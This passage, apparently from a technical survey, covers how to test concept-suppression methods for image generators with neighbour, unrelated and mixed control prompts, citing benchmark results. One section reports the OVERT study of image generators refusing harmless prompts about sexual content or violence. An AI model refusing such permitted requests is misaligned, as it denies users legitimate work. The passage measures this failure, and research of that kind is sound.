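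Both results make sense, since damage falls mostly on related concepts. Telling the method to preserve tigers probably also limits how far it can change cats. Protecting houses can prevent little damage, because they are hardly harmed anyway. In EraseBench's main tests, CLIP recognised a house in every image after cats were suppressed, with all five methods.

Once tigers are in the retain set, they have been used to build the suppression, so the tester needs a similar animal that was left out, such as a lynx. In steering methods, the "retain set" may be everything except the target, which makes an overlap with the controls easy to miss. When Shivam and colleagues suppressed Barack Obama, they calculated what to preserve from all the prompts in their collection that did not name him, including prompts about Joe Biden, who was also one of the controls.

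Comparing two methods raises the same problem if only one was built to preserve tigers. The fairest controls are concepts that neither method was built to preserve.

### A split for "cat"

The table shows one way to divide example prompts when "cat" is the target. A real test would need many more of each kind.

| Prompt set | Building | Tuning | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target prompts | a photo of a cat | a tabby watching the rain | a kitten asleep in a laundry basket; descriptions that avoid the word "cat" |
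| Neighbour controls | tiger (retain set) | panther | lynx, cheetah |
| Unrelated-concept controls | chair (retain set) | bus | bicycle |
| Unrelated-category controls | none | a harbour in the style of Rembrandt | a harbour in the style of Claude Monet |
| Mixed prompts | none | a cat beside a bookshelf | a cat on a red sofa beside a lamp |
| Seeds | 1–20 | 21–40 | 41–60 |

The developer should assign prompts to the three sets before generating any images with an edited model. Screening prompts on the base model first is fine, because it doesn't show which strength or method will do best. The tuning set also needs some descriptions, from different paraphrase families than those in the test. If it contains only direct requests for cats, the developer may choose a strength that is too weak for other kinds of prompts.

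Tigers can still appear in the final report, under a separate heading for protected concepts. If the edited model generates worse images of tigers even though they were in the retain set, the method has failed at something it was designed to do. Averaging the results for tigers and lynxes would hide the difference between concepts the method was designed to preserve and those it was not.

The test set stays held out only as long as nobody uses its results to adjust the suppression. If the developer responds to poor pictures of lynxes by lowering the suppression strength or adding lynxes to the retain set, the next test will need prompts for a different animal.

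## Control prompts for similar concepts

A developer can easily name animals that look like a cat, such as tigers and lynxes, but is less likely to guess that suppressing Pikachu may stop a model from drawing bananas. Few researchers have looked for either kind of damage. Wei and colleagues surveyed nine papers that introduce suppression methods and ten earlier benchmarks. By their count, none of the method papers tested similar concepts, and only three of the benchmarks (HUB, EraseBench and SEE) did. Moon and colleagues, however, credit the MACE paper with a limited test on, for example, other artists' styles. The three benchmarks and EMMA each use a different method to choose similar concepts.

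### Words close to the target in a text encoder

Concepts with embeddings similar to the target's are natural candidates for damage. HUB finds them with CLIP, whose text encoder is also part of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each target, Moon and colleagues take the 100 terms with the highest CLIP scores from WordNet, a large database of English words. They generate ten images of each term with the prompt "a photo of [term]". The model's "pinpoint-ness" is the share of images that show the prompted term.

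The table gives results for six of the terms near Pikachu. Moon and colleagues picked these six by hand as illustrations. Each figure is the number of images out of ten that showed the prompted term.

| Prompted term | Base model | UCE | Concept Ablation | MACE | ESD | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| lemon | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| yellow bird | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
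| bunny | 8 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| minion | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| mickey | 9 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Ten images are too few to interpret small differences, and the model edited with UCE even produced more bunnies than the base model. But a fall from eight bananas to one is unlikely to be chance. In one published example, the model edited with MACE produced a banana in the wrong colour, possibly because removing Pikachu also removed some of the yellow.

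Averaged over HUB's four categories of target, pinpoint-ness was 59.2% for the base model, 53.5% for UCE, 26.0% for ESD and 13.1% for Selective Amnesia (SA), which fine-tunes the model to draw a substitute for the target. UCE reduced the base model's score on neighbouring concepts by about a tenth, ESD by more than half and SA by nearly four fifths.

UCE's figure is high partly because UCE often failed to remove the target. For painting styles, its pinpoint-ness was almost the same as the base model's (69.6% versus 69.8%), but it still produced the target style in 36.3% of images, down from 63.8% before suppression. It suppressed celebrities almost completely, but its pinpoint-ness for them fell from 48.2% to 37.1%.

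The procedure takes little effort and doesn't rely on anyone's judgment of which concepts are similar, but the list it produces is rough. The base model failed on two images in five, and testers cannot measure damage to a term that the model never draws. Single words are also ambiguous. For example, "prince", one of the terms near Taylor Swift, could mean the musician or a king's son. An automatic ranking may also return synonyms of the target, which the tester has to move to the target prompts. Since all 100 terms are close to the target, HUB's test cannot show whether closeness is what puts them at risk.

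### A language model's list

For EMMA, Wei and colleagues asked ChatGPT to name the five concepts most similar to each target within the same domain, such as objects, celebrities or art styles. This is quick and produces concepts that people would recognise as similar. Most suppression methods preserved these concepts less well than randomly chosen ones.

The restriction to one domain is also the main weakness. Asked the same question about Pikachu, a language model would presumably list other cartoon characters and no fruit. HUB's results for Van Gogh show how much such a list can miss. After MACE suppressed his style, the model still drew Manet in nine images out of ten and Renoir in seven. A tester who checked only painters might have missed that the same model drew Darwin in three images out of ten and Woolf in none, although the base model had drawn each of them in nine. Darwin and Woolf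 weren't painters, but like Van Gogh they are famous people whom captions often call by surname, which may be why CLIP scored them as close to him.

Five neighbours is also a very small number, and the list may change if the tester repeats the question or uses another language model. Testers who use this approach should publish the list with their results.

### Named relations

To build EraseBench, Amara and colleagues first chose which kinds of relation between concepts to test. They collected candidate concepts from language models, ImageNet's category tree and, for painters, the WikiArt collection. People then checked whether existing generators could draw each concept and removed those that the generators consistently got wrong. Each concept has more than ten prompts, from simple to elaborate, and each prompt has ten images.

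The table shows how often CLIP recognised the neighbours before and after suppression.

| Relation | Example | Base model | MACE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual likeness | suppress cat, test tiger and cheetah | 85.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| Artistic style | suppress Van Gogh, test Cézanne and Bernard | 69.0% | 49.2% | 27.4% | 22.8% |
| Subset and superset | suppress goldfish, test guppy and koi | 92.1% | 66.9% | 60.1% | 36.7% |
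| Habitual pairs | suppress sun, test moon | 88.5% | 70.7% | 64.6% | 57.5% |

If Amara and colleagues had tested only visually similar concepts, these three methods would have looked equally harmful. For artistic styles, Receler lost two thirds of the base model's accuracy, while MACE lost less than a third. Habitual pairs are a useful addition because even when the two things don't look alike, captions often mention them together, which may be enough to link them inside the model.

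UCE, which is not in the table, did best on visually similar objects, at 82.7%. This was again partly because it removed less. CLIP still detected the target in 41.8% of its images, compared with 8.1% to 24.5% for the other four methods tested.

Recognition rates also don't capture some of UCE's damage, because a tiger can be recognisable even when its legs are distorted. Amara and colleagues scored images with a model trained on human ratings, where a higher score means fewer visible distortions. For concepts that resemble cats, the score fell from 87.7 to 72.4 after UCE suppressed "cat", slightly lower than the 73.5 for MACE and 74.6 for AdvUnlearn. Eleven people also compared pairs of images, one from the base model and one from UCE's, and tended to prefer the base model's for overall quality and freedom from distortions.

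The relations overlap. A guppy, for example, is neither a subset nor a superset of a goldfish, but another small fish that would fit just as well under visual likeness. The differences between the rows may therefore come partly from the choice of examples. The approach also takes a lot of work, which keeps the samples small. The averages cover 10 targets for visual likeness, 15 artists, 8 targets for subsets and supersets, and 10 for habitual pairs.

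### Counting changed attributes

For SEE, Saha and colleagues measured how far each control is from the target using the similarity between their CLIP embeddings, much as HUB does. They also used an "edit distance", the smallest number of attributes to add, remove or replace to turn the target's description into the control's. If the target is "red car", then "blue car" is one edit away and "small blue car" is two.

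By either measure, all six methods did more damage to controls closer to the target. HUB lacks this comparison, and the result supports using embeddings to find neighbours. In one example, every method that suppressed "blue couch" also left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

Across all non-target concepts, CLIP recognised the prompted concept in an average of 92.2% of the base model's images and 53.3% to 66.9% of the edited models' images. These losses are surprisingly large, given that MACE scored 55.5% here but suppressing cats had almost no effect on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes in its developers' own test. A prompt such as "a large blue metallic bus" is probably easier to disrupt than "a photo of a bus", but the base model scored well on such prompts, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

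Anyone can calculate edit distance and get the same answer, but it works only for everyday objects with simple attributes. It treats a change from red to blue as equal to a change from wooden to metallic, and it does not measure whether a bus or a fork is more similar to a car. It is also of little use when the target is simply "car", because every description of a car then belongs to the target.

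A control that is broader than the target creates a further problem. When "red car" is suppressed, SEE counts "car" as a control one change away. A red car is a correct response to "car", but it also shows that the suppression has failed. A tester could avoid this conflict by using only controls that exclude the target, such as "blue car".

### Damage outside the neighbourhood

If most of the damage falls close to the target, a good list of neighbours will detect most of it. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, tested this by choosing 24 controls for each target: 8 near, 8 at a middle distance and 8 far away. They compared images from before and after suppression and combined the changes in content and style into one damage score. If the damage were spread evenly, each group would account for a third of the total.

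When the target was an object, about 40% of the damage fell on the near group and 28% on the far group. For artists' styles, the shares were nearly equal, at about 34% and 33%. Near concepts made up about 47% of the eight worst-affected controls for objects and 37% for styles. A tester who checked only the eight nearest concepts would have missed more than half of the worst cases, even for objects.

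The true pattern may be less even than this, because the score counts any change between the two images. That includes harmless changes, such as a different background, which probably occur at every distance. The shares also leave out the total amount of damage, so an even spread could mean that every concept was damaged or that hardly any were. Still, the large losses EraseBench reports for similar artists suggest that suppressing a style can do severe damage, and a short list of related painters will probably not capture all of it.

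### Does shared appearance explain the damage?

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, argue that neighbours suffer because they share visual structure with the target. Their starting point is AdaVD, a steering method that edits the values in the cross-attention layers. If t is the target's value and v the value of a word in the prompt, AdaVD replaces v with

v − (t · v / t · t) t.

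The edit removes the part of v that points in the target's direction. A gate weakens it for words whose values are unlike the target's.

The trouble, according to Upman and colleagues, is that t contains more than the target. Snoopy's value also carries shapes and textures common to many cartoon characters, so removing all of it harms Mickey Mouse as well. Their method, CARE, records the values of a few "anchor" concepts that the model should keep, six by default, and replaces t in the formula with

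d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t.

Here the M rows of B are the anchors' values and I is the identity matrix. The calculation shrinks the parts of t that are prominent among the anchors and leaves the rest relatively large. When γ is very large, CARE becomes the same as AdaVD. A smaller γ protects the anchors more.

If this account is right, suppressing Snoopy should damage images of other cartoon characters more than images of unrelated things. The table shows the FID between the base model's images and the edited model's for five controls. A lower FID means less change.

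| Control concept | Concept Ablation | MACE | AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey Mouse | 38.4 | 118.0 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| SpongeBob | 41.6 | 111.9 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Pikachu | 29.7 | 82.0 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Dog | 27.8 | 43.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Legislator | 27.4 | 66.0 | 6.1 | 5.3 |

With Concept Ablation and MACE, the three cartoon characters changed most, as the account predicts. The low figures for "dog" are also consistent with it, since Snoopy is a dog but doesn't look much like a real one. The results for AdaVD, the method the account was meant to explain, are less consistent with it, because images of legislators changed slightly more than images of Mickey Mouse or Pikachu. FID also depends on how varied the images of a concept are, so comparisons between rows are rough.

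A better test is to protect the shared structure and see whether the damage falls. CARE changed all five controls less than AdaVD did. The improvement was largest for Mickey Mouse (23%) and Pikachu (18%), but it was only slightly larger for SpongeBob (13%) than for the legislator (12%).

Upman and colleagues also varied the anchors while suppressing Bruce Lee, with Tom Cruise as the control. Of the four kinds of anchor tried, those closely related to Lee protected Cruise least, with an FID for Cruise of 10.0, compared with 6.5 for the default anchors. They should have protected him best, because they should capture the most shared structure. The suppression of Lee was also weaker, which Upman and colleagues attribute to the anchors protecting part of Lee's own identity. That doesn't explain the extra damage to Cruise, because protecting too much should leave him more intact. The experiment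 was small, with one target, one control and one seed setting.

The same paper's CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its caption, give reason to doubt the improvement. With Snoopy suppressed, SpongeBob's score was 27.3 for the base model and for AdaVD, but 22.7 for CARE. MACE reduced SpongeBob's score to 21.6 when SpongeBob was one of its targets. Mickey Mouse and Pikachu also had lower CLIP scores under CARE, even though their FID had improved. Upman and colleagues treat these scores as secondary and do not discuss the drop. It may be an error, since SpongeBob's score was 27.2 when CARE suppressed Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together. Until someone repeats the experiment, the FID figures alone are weak evidence that CARE preserves similar concepts better.

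Shared appearance also doesn't explain some of the damage in HUB. It could explain the discoloured banana, but after ESD suppressed Pikachu, the model still drew yellow birds in eight out of ten images but bananas in only two. Virginia Woolf's portrait has no obvious resemblance to Van Gogh's brushwork either.

Collateral damage also depends on what replaces the target. *UnHype* (2026) includes pictures from a model that redirected "chain saw" either to a suitable broader concept or to an empty prompt. Hand saws and power drills lost their characteristic look with the empty prompt but stayed intact with the broader concept. A chain saw shares the same visual structure with a hand saw in both cases, so that cannot be the only cause of the damage. In the same tests, redirecting "golf ball" to an empty prompt turned pictures of golf clubs into something closer to landscapes. A tester who chose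 neighbours by appearance alone would have left out golf clubs, because they don't look like golf balls.

### Neighbours of nudity and violence

These ways of choosing neighbours work less well for broad harmful categories. When nudity is the target, the images most worth protecting are legitimate pictures of bodies: a mother breastfeeding, an anatomical drawing, a swimmer, a marble statue. For violence, they might include surgery, boxing and a museum's war paintings. Some images are borderline, such as a Renaissance nude, which could be a control or a target depending on why the developer is suppressing nudity. The developer must decide which it is before the test.

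CLIP's closest terms are a poor substitute for such a list. HUB's neighbours for its harmful category include sensible terms such as "baby" and "doll", but also "machine" and "photograph". Tests with these terms still showed severe damage. Moon and colleagues used each method to suppress nudity, violence and disturbing content together in a single model. The base model drew a baby in all ten images and a machine in eight. ESD's model drew neither in any image, and MACE's drew one baby and no machines.

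The averages show that suppression does not have to cause this damage. MACE, ESD and SLD each cut harmful content by nearly half, but pinpoint-ness fell from 60.9% for the base model to 54.1% for SLD, compared with 13.3% for MACE and 12.4% for ESD. UCE scored 57.1%, but it barely suppressed anything, and harmful content still appeared in 60.3% of images.

For EMMA, Wei and colleagues replaced similar concepts from the same domain with neutral, safe concepts that look similar, because the concepts closest to one harmful category are other harmful categories. This avoids counting a lost ability to generate gore as damage when the target is nudity. A developer who wants to suppress only one category may still need to know about such effects, which belong under a separate heading.

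Research on over-refusal, where a safety system rejects a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, offers a larger supply of prompts. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,600 harmless prompts for image generators in nine categories, including sexual content, violence, self-harm and illegal activities. For most categories, a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turned harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse into descriptions of images. For violence and discrimination, Gemini wrote the prompts directly.

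Gemini then filtered out prompts that had become harmful. For example, a question about how forgery works had turned into a request for a picture of someone forging a signature on a cheque. People checked 100 prompts per category, and in every category more than 92% of those Gemini had passed were harmless. Finally, Cheng and colleagues ran each prompt eight times through another model, Chameleon-7B, and kept only those it refused often enough, to remove prompts too obviously harmless to be a useful test.

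On a sample of 1,800 of these prompts, refusal rates ranged from 2.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 51.7% for the web version of DALL-E 3. Imagen 3 refused 68.0% of the harmless prompts about sexual content, and FLUX1.1 Pro refused 86.5% of those about violence. Some filters seem to respond more to alarming words than to meaning. For example, the web version of DALL-E 3 rejected a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted a realistic version.

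These rates measure how often a system refused a prompt, which Cheng and colleagues defined as returning no image or a blacked-out one. They excluded models with suppressed concepts. An edited model normally returns a picture whatever the prompt, so the tester has to check whether the picture shows what the prompt described. Prompts chosen for their alarming words should be good at exposing methods that react to those words. They are less suited to finding damage to subjects that can be described without such words, such as anatomy or breastfeeding, and the tester will probably have to write extra prompts for these.

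The tester should also screen the prompts on the base model, checking both that it can draw them and that the pictures aren't harmful. Even harmless prompts sometimes produce harmful pictures. A majority vote of three vision-language models found harmful content in 10.8% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's images from the sample, and in 6.0% of those from the prompts about sexual content. If the base model produces pornography when asked for a life-drawing class, an edited model that changes the picture is working as intended. The tester should exclude such matched pairs before calculating the damage and report how many there were.

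## Control prompts for unrelated concepts and categories

Suppose a developer suppresses "cat" and the edited model then draws lynxes badly. The edit may have damaged animals that resemble cats, or it may have made the model worse at drawing everything. Pictures of something unrelated, such as bicycles, help to separate these explanations. If the model draws bicycles as well as before, the damage is probably confined to cats and their relatives, but if its bicycles have worsened as much as its lynxes, resemblance to cats explains little of the damage.

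Prompts for unrelated concepts serve as what experimenters call a negative control, a measurement that the treatment should leave unchanged. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), for example, tests suppression with one set of prompts for the target's neighbours and a separate set for control concepts. A change in a negative control is informative but doesn't prove damage, because the detector may have made a mistake or the prompt may have been more closely related to the target than the tester thought.

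Bicycles are unrelated-concept controls. They can share a prompt template and a detector with lynxes, so the tester can compare the two losses directly. A harbour in the style of Monet is an unrelated-category control, which shows whether the damage extends to a different kind of ability. Recognising a style takes a different detector, so a five-point loss in styles is not equivalent to a five-point loss in bicycles. General captions, such as those in COCO, come closest to what ordinary users ask for, so they help estimate how much damage those users would notice. They are less useful for finding the cause, because one caption may combine people, objects and a setting. Some COCO captions mention cats, and the tester has to remove those first.

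### Styles against objects

Early researchers rarely examined damage across categories. In *UNLEARNCANVAS*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten papers on suppression methods and found that none had measured how suppressing one style affected other styles. They built a benchmark in response, which SAeUron's developers later used.

UnlearnCanvas uses an online image service to redraw 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object in 60 styles, producing 24,000 stylised pictures. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures and trains a classifier to recognise both the object and the style. After a method suppresses one concept, the tester scores in-domain retention on concepts of the same kind as the target (style or object) and cross-domain retention on concepts of the other kind. If the target is Van Gogh's style, prompts for a dog in any other style test in-domain retention,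 and prompts for horses and other objects test cross-domain retention.

The uniform styles made the scores much more reliable. The classifier identified the style correctly in 98% of the fine-tuned model's images. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same approach with real paintings from WikiArt, a classifier correctly labelled only 56.7% of the generated images, so a tester could hardly tell whether the model had lost a style or the classifier had misidentified it.

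Suppressing a concept can damage a different category more than it damages other concepts in the same category. When SAeUron suppressed objects in this benchmark, styles fared worse than the other objects, and a test limited to objects would not have measured that damage.

The design has two weaknesses. Its base model has been fine-tuned on a tidy set of 20 objects and 60 styles, and an ordinary generator may behave differently. The in-domain score also averages the target's neighbours together with unrelated concepts, so when "cat" is the target, dogs and bears are combined with objects that look nothing like a cat.

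### Random and similar objects in EMMA

EMMA separates similar objects from randomly chosen ones. For each target object, Wei and colleagues chose 15 other COCO objects at random, in addition to five similar ones named by ChatGPT. Each prompt was "an image of" followed by the object's name. The table shows how often the detector found the prompted object. FMN (Forget-Me-Not), which trains the model to ignore the target's name, has its own base model because it was built on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

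| Model | Target | Random objects | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (1.4) | 94.3% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Concept Ablation | 83.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 91.6% | 79.4% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| Base model (2.1) | 92.7% | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| FMN | 94.2% | 75.0% | 80.3% |

The base model draws random and similar objects equally well, so the losses on each can be compared directly. ESD lost 19.9 points on similar objects and 6.6 on random ones. If general damage affects all objects equally, about a third of ESD's loss on similar objects is unrelated to their resemblance to the target. The share is about a fifth for MACE (2.8 of 15.1 points) and about an eighth for UCE (1.0 of 8.5).

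Even these shares may be too high, because the random draw excludes only the target. If the five similar objects are also in the pool of 78, a draw of 15 will include about one of them on average. For UCE, this overlap could account for half of the one-point loss on random objects. A tester can avoid this by removing the similar objects before the draw.

Random controls fare much worse when the target is a painter's style. The base model produced a recognisable style in 67.5% of images for randomly chosen painters. This fell to 62.4% with MACE, 39.7% with UCE and 31.3% with ESD. These drops fit the finding in the previous section that suppressing a style damages near and distant concepts almost equally. For styles, a random painter is therefore a poor stand-in for an unrelated concept, so the tester also needs controls from another category.

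EMMA includes one such test, in which the target is unsafe content and the random controls are everyday objects. Four of the five methods hardly affected the controls. MACE, for example, scored 95.3%, compared with 95.1% for the base model.

MACE looked much worse when tested on general captions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used 13 methods to suppress nudity, violence and horror, then generated an image for each of 10,000 COCO captions. MACE's images matched their captions worst, with a CLIP score of 16.4, compared with 24.7 for ESD-u. This may be because full sentences are easier to disrupt than object names, or because Chen and colleagues targeted several categories of unsafe content, whereas EMMA suppresses one at a time. Either way, the result for bare object names doesn't show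 that MACE can suppress a long list of unsafe concepts without harming unrelated images.

### Two results that look wrong

FMN barely suppresses objects. The detector found the target in 94.2% of FMN's images, slightly more than in the base model's. Yet recognition of random objects fell from 92.9% to 75.0%, damage that the target prompts alone would not reveal.

The edited model therefore drew the target more reliably than the objects it was supposed to preserve. Resemblance to the target can't explain this, since the edit degraded random objects more than similar ones. One possible reason is that FMN changes much more of the model. Wei and colleagues list 866 million trained parameters for FMN, compared with 19 million for UCE. FMN also needs training data, and if that data consists of pictures of the target, the training may have reinforced the target while disturbing everything else.

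Oddly, suppressing one celebrity also appeared to improve images of others. After UCE suppressed one celebrity, the detector recognised randomly chosen other celebrities in 86.6% of images, compared with 78.7% for the base model. Concept Ablation and MACE raised the figure to about 90%.

The base model's score on the celebrity controls looks too low, although suppression could conceivably make other portraits clearer. When the same 50 celebrities served as targets, the base model drew them recognisably in 89.7% of images. Random controls from the same pool, with the same prompt template, should score about the same. They do for objects (94.3% and 94.4%) and styles (67.8% and 67.5%), but the celebrity controls score 11 points lower. Perhaps the draw included too many people whom the model draws poorly, and the edited models were tested on a different selection. Generating matched pairs for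 the same people with the same seeds would show which explanation is right.

A control score well above the base model's is therefore a reason to check the measurement. Capping such scores at the base model's level would hide the problem, and averaging them with real losses would make the method look less harmful than it is.

### Each concept as a control for the others

A tester can also get controls without writing new prompts. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu and colleagues chose 13 concepts: ten objects, such as a church and a golf ball, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They suppressed each concept in turn and used the other 12 as controls, with ten images per control. This gives 120 control images for each edited model and 1,560 for each suppression method.

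The figures given earlier for recognition of unrelated concepts, 75% for UCE and 52% for gradient ascent, come from this test. The other methods fell between them. RECE, which repeats a UCE-style edit to remove what the previous round missed, scored 71.7%, ESD-x 71.3% and ESD-u 70.4%. Task Vector, which trains a model to draw the target and then shifts the weights the opposite way, scored 60.4%, and STEREO, which uses adversarial training, scored 52.8%. Gradient ascent did worst even though Lu and colleagues had kept its training short to limit the damage. They don't report a control score for the unedited model, but its images were recognised 78.0% of the time in another of their tests, so UCE probably lost about three points.

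The design produces a grid with targets as rows and controls as columns. Each row shows how much damage suppressing one target does, and each column shows how easily one control is damaged. Bui and colleagues used a larger grid of this kind and found that oboes and bell cotes were damaged whichever target was suppressed. Lu and colleagues' grid has only ten images per cell, which is too few for such findings, so only its averages are very informative.

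Those averages also combine two kinds of control, objects and styles. The controls are nine objects and three styles when the target is "church", and ten objects and two styles when it is Van Gogh. It is debatable whether Picasso, one of those two styles, is unrelated to Van Gogh. Lu and colleagues ask whether suppressing Van Gogh should also remove related styles such as Edvard Munch's. Reporting objects and styles separately would take no extra effort and would make the results much easier to interpret.

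### Why SEE and EMMA disagree

Results for edited models differ widely between SEE and EMMA, although the two seem to measure nearly the same thing. Both use the 79 COCO objects and Stable Diffusion 1.4, and in both the base model draws the control concepts more than 90% of the time.

| | EMMA, random objects | SEE, all preserved concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | the object's name | the name, plus 63 descriptions with size, colour and material |
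| Controls per target object | 15 | 78 objects and their descriptions |
| Images per prompt | 30 | 4 |
| Detector | ML-Decoder, trained on COCO objects | CLIP (shown here) and three question-answering models |
| Base model | 94.4% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 93.4% | 66.9% |
| MACE | 91.6% | 55.5% |
| ESD | 87.8% | 53.9% |

EMMA reports that a model edited with UCE loses about one in a hundred unrelated objects, while SEE reports that it loses more than a quarter of everything it should keep.

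Saha and colleagues ran the test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and UCE scored about 67% on both, so the model version doesn't explain the difference. The choice of objects can't explain much of it either. SEE's average includes close neighbours, such as wine glasses when the target is "cup", but a random draw of 15 objects includes them in the same proportion. UCE scored 86.0% even on EMMA's similar objects, far above SEE's overall average.

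The choice of detector probably has a small effect on the result. UCE's score ranges from 64.9% to 67.5% across SEE's four detectors, so no single faulty detector produced the result. When Wei and colleagues compared detectors with human labels, CLIP lost more accuracy than ML-Decoder on edited models' images, which could exaggerate the damage measured in SEE. But they tested images made from prompts for suppressed objects, so the same weakness may not affect images made from control prompts.

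SEE and EMMA differ most in their prompts, because nearly all of SEE's prompts name attributes as well as the object. SEE's detectors check for the whole concept, so a blue bus presumably fails as a "red bus", while EMMA's detector checks only for a bus. SEE therefore counts lost colours and materials as well as lost objects. The results of Lu and colleagues also suggest that prompt wording helps explain the difference in measured loss. They used plain object names, as EMMA does, and found a similarly small loss for UCE. They found this even though they redirected the target to a blank prompt, whereas EMMA redirects "cat" to "animal".

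The targets may also matter, because some of SEE's are descriptions, such as "blue couch" or "large bed". An edit aimed at "blue couch" could also affect the word "blue", which appears in a quarter of all prompts. In one of SEE's examples, every method that suppressed "green broccoli" left the model unable to draw a green handbag. EMMA's targets share no such words with the controls. If SEE's average includes many descriptive targets, this could explain much of the gap.

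SEE's base score also needs checking, because a base score that is too high would inflate the estimated damage. Saha and colleagues report that the unedited model drew forks, beds and toasters correctly in only 37% to 38% of images, but averaged 92.7% across all target concepts. If both figures cover the same 79 objects, the other 76 must average about 95%. That is possible, but high for prompts like "a small green metallic banana".

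The most likely explanation is that UCE leaves plain requests for unrelated objects almost intact and does much more harm to requests with attributes. Researchers could test this directly on Saha and colleagues' images by scoring those made from bare names separately from those made from descriptions, and scoring each object separately from its attributes. Until then, a developer should include both kinds of control prompt and report their results separately.

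### Keeping the target out of control images

A concept with a different name from the target is not necessarily unrelated to it. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that methods which learn from pictures of the target may also suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose. For such methods, testers should compare what the concepts look like as well as what the words mean, and they must do this before testing the edited model. Otherwise, they could remove any damaged control by claiming it was related after all, which would guarantee a good score.

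Even a well-chosen control prompt can produce the target concept without mentioning it. If the target is cats, for example, the original model may well respond to a prompt for a cosy living room with a picture that has a cat on the sofa. If the edited model generates the room without the cat, the images differ because the suppression worked, but a comparison of the matched pair will count the difference as damage.

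In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) studied when a concept takes shape during denoising. They needed to start from images without the concept, but glasses sometimes appeared on faces, and mountains in landscapes, when the prompt didn't mention them. They therefore checked every image with a question-answering model and discarded the seeds that had produced the concept. If too few seeds remained, they also used negative guidance, which steers the model away from a named concept at each step. Negative guidance alone was unreliable, and they cite earlier work showing that adding words like "no" to the prompt is ineffective.

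Seed filtering suits a suppression test well. The tester generates the control images with the base model, runs the cat detector on them, and drops any matched pair whose base image contains a cat. Negative guidance is riskier because it also suppresses cats, so applying it to both models could hide the difference the test is meant to measure. If a prompt keeps producing cats, replacing it is safer.

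Testers should filter the image pairs using only the base model's images. If a cat appears in the edited model's image of a living room but not in the base model's, the suppression has failed, and the tester should report it. Testers should also keep the pairs that the filter removes, because they show whether the edited model still draws cats when the prompt doesn't mention them.

When the target is unsafe content, a harmlessly worded prompt can still produce an unsafe image, as happened with the over-refusal prompts. Chen and colleagues had experts label 8,015 images generated from four collections of risky prompts. An automatic tool rated many of the prompts harmless, but nearly half of the images from those prompts were unsafe. Ordinary captions should produce far fewer unsafe images, but a tester can't assume they will produce none.

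Many general captions describe people, so they are not entirely unrelated to nudity either. Chen and colleagues measured how much more often each method removed exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals than feet, armpits and bellies. The largest difference was 12 percentage points, for a medium setting of SLD. SalUn, which fine-tunes the weights most closely tied to the target, removed the harmless body parts more often, by 6 points. Removing some harmless parts is appropriate, because dressing a naked person also covers the belly. But prompts for barefoot runners or swimmers would show whether a method has gone too far, because their feet should still be bare.

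### Who appears when the prompt doesn't say

Control images can pass every test for objects and still have changed in other important ways. For example, the prompt "a person walking down a street while holding an umbrella" may produce a person, a street and an umbrella both before and after a developer suppresses "clock", but the edited model may draw men more often than the base model did.

Wei and colleagues test for this with 15 sets of three prompts, which differ only in whether they mention a person, a woman or a man. They generate ten images per prompt and calculate

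B = average of [similarity(neutral, man) − similarity(neutral, woman)].

A positive score means the images for "a person" look more like those for "a man". For ethnicity, they use ten sets of prompts and compare the neutral images with those for White, Black and Asian people, with White as the reference group. They measure similarity with CLIP, which responds to content, and SSIM, which compares the structure of two images.

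With CLIP, the gender score was 0.005 for the base model and 0.014 after ESD suppressed an object. It was also higher than the base model's when ESD suppressed celebrities, styles, unsafe content or logos. With SSIM, the gender score for objects barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.050. For ethnicity, ESD's CLIP scores were equal to or lower than the base model's in all five groups of targets, which doesn't support Wei and colleagues' claim that ESD also consistently amplifies ethnic bias. UCE, MACE and Concept Ablation had mixed results.

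FMN had the best results, with lower bias scores than its base model for both gender and ethnicity, but this may be another sign of damage. The score compares two similarities, so it would also fall towards zero if the model started to draw the same vague figure for "a man", "a woman" and an unspecified person. Since FMN also damaged unrelated objects, its low scores are weak evidence of fairness.

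It is also hard to tell from the averages what a user would see. Wei and colleagues show examples in which ESD's pictures of "people" clearly look more like its pictures of men, although the difference in the averages is below 0.1. Counts would be easier to interpret. People who don't know which model made each image could record the apparent gender and ethnicity of everyone in the neutral pictures, and the tester could then compare the proportions for the base and edited models. The same labellers should also check the pictures of women and men, because a model that can no longer draw them differently could otherwise appear unbiased.

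## Mixed prompts: damage to the rest of the same image

An edited model can stop drawing cats and still draw a good sofa from the prompt "a red sofa", but leave out the sofa when the prompt is "a cat asleep on a red sofa". The tester won't find this damage with separate target and control prompts, because the target images are checked only for cats and the control prompts don't mention cats.

Such damage is likely because the embedding of "sofa" contains some information about the cat, and methods such as MACE deliberately edit the words around the target. Ren and colleagues give the example of a prompt for Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake at night. The edited model removed the fireworks along with Iron Man.

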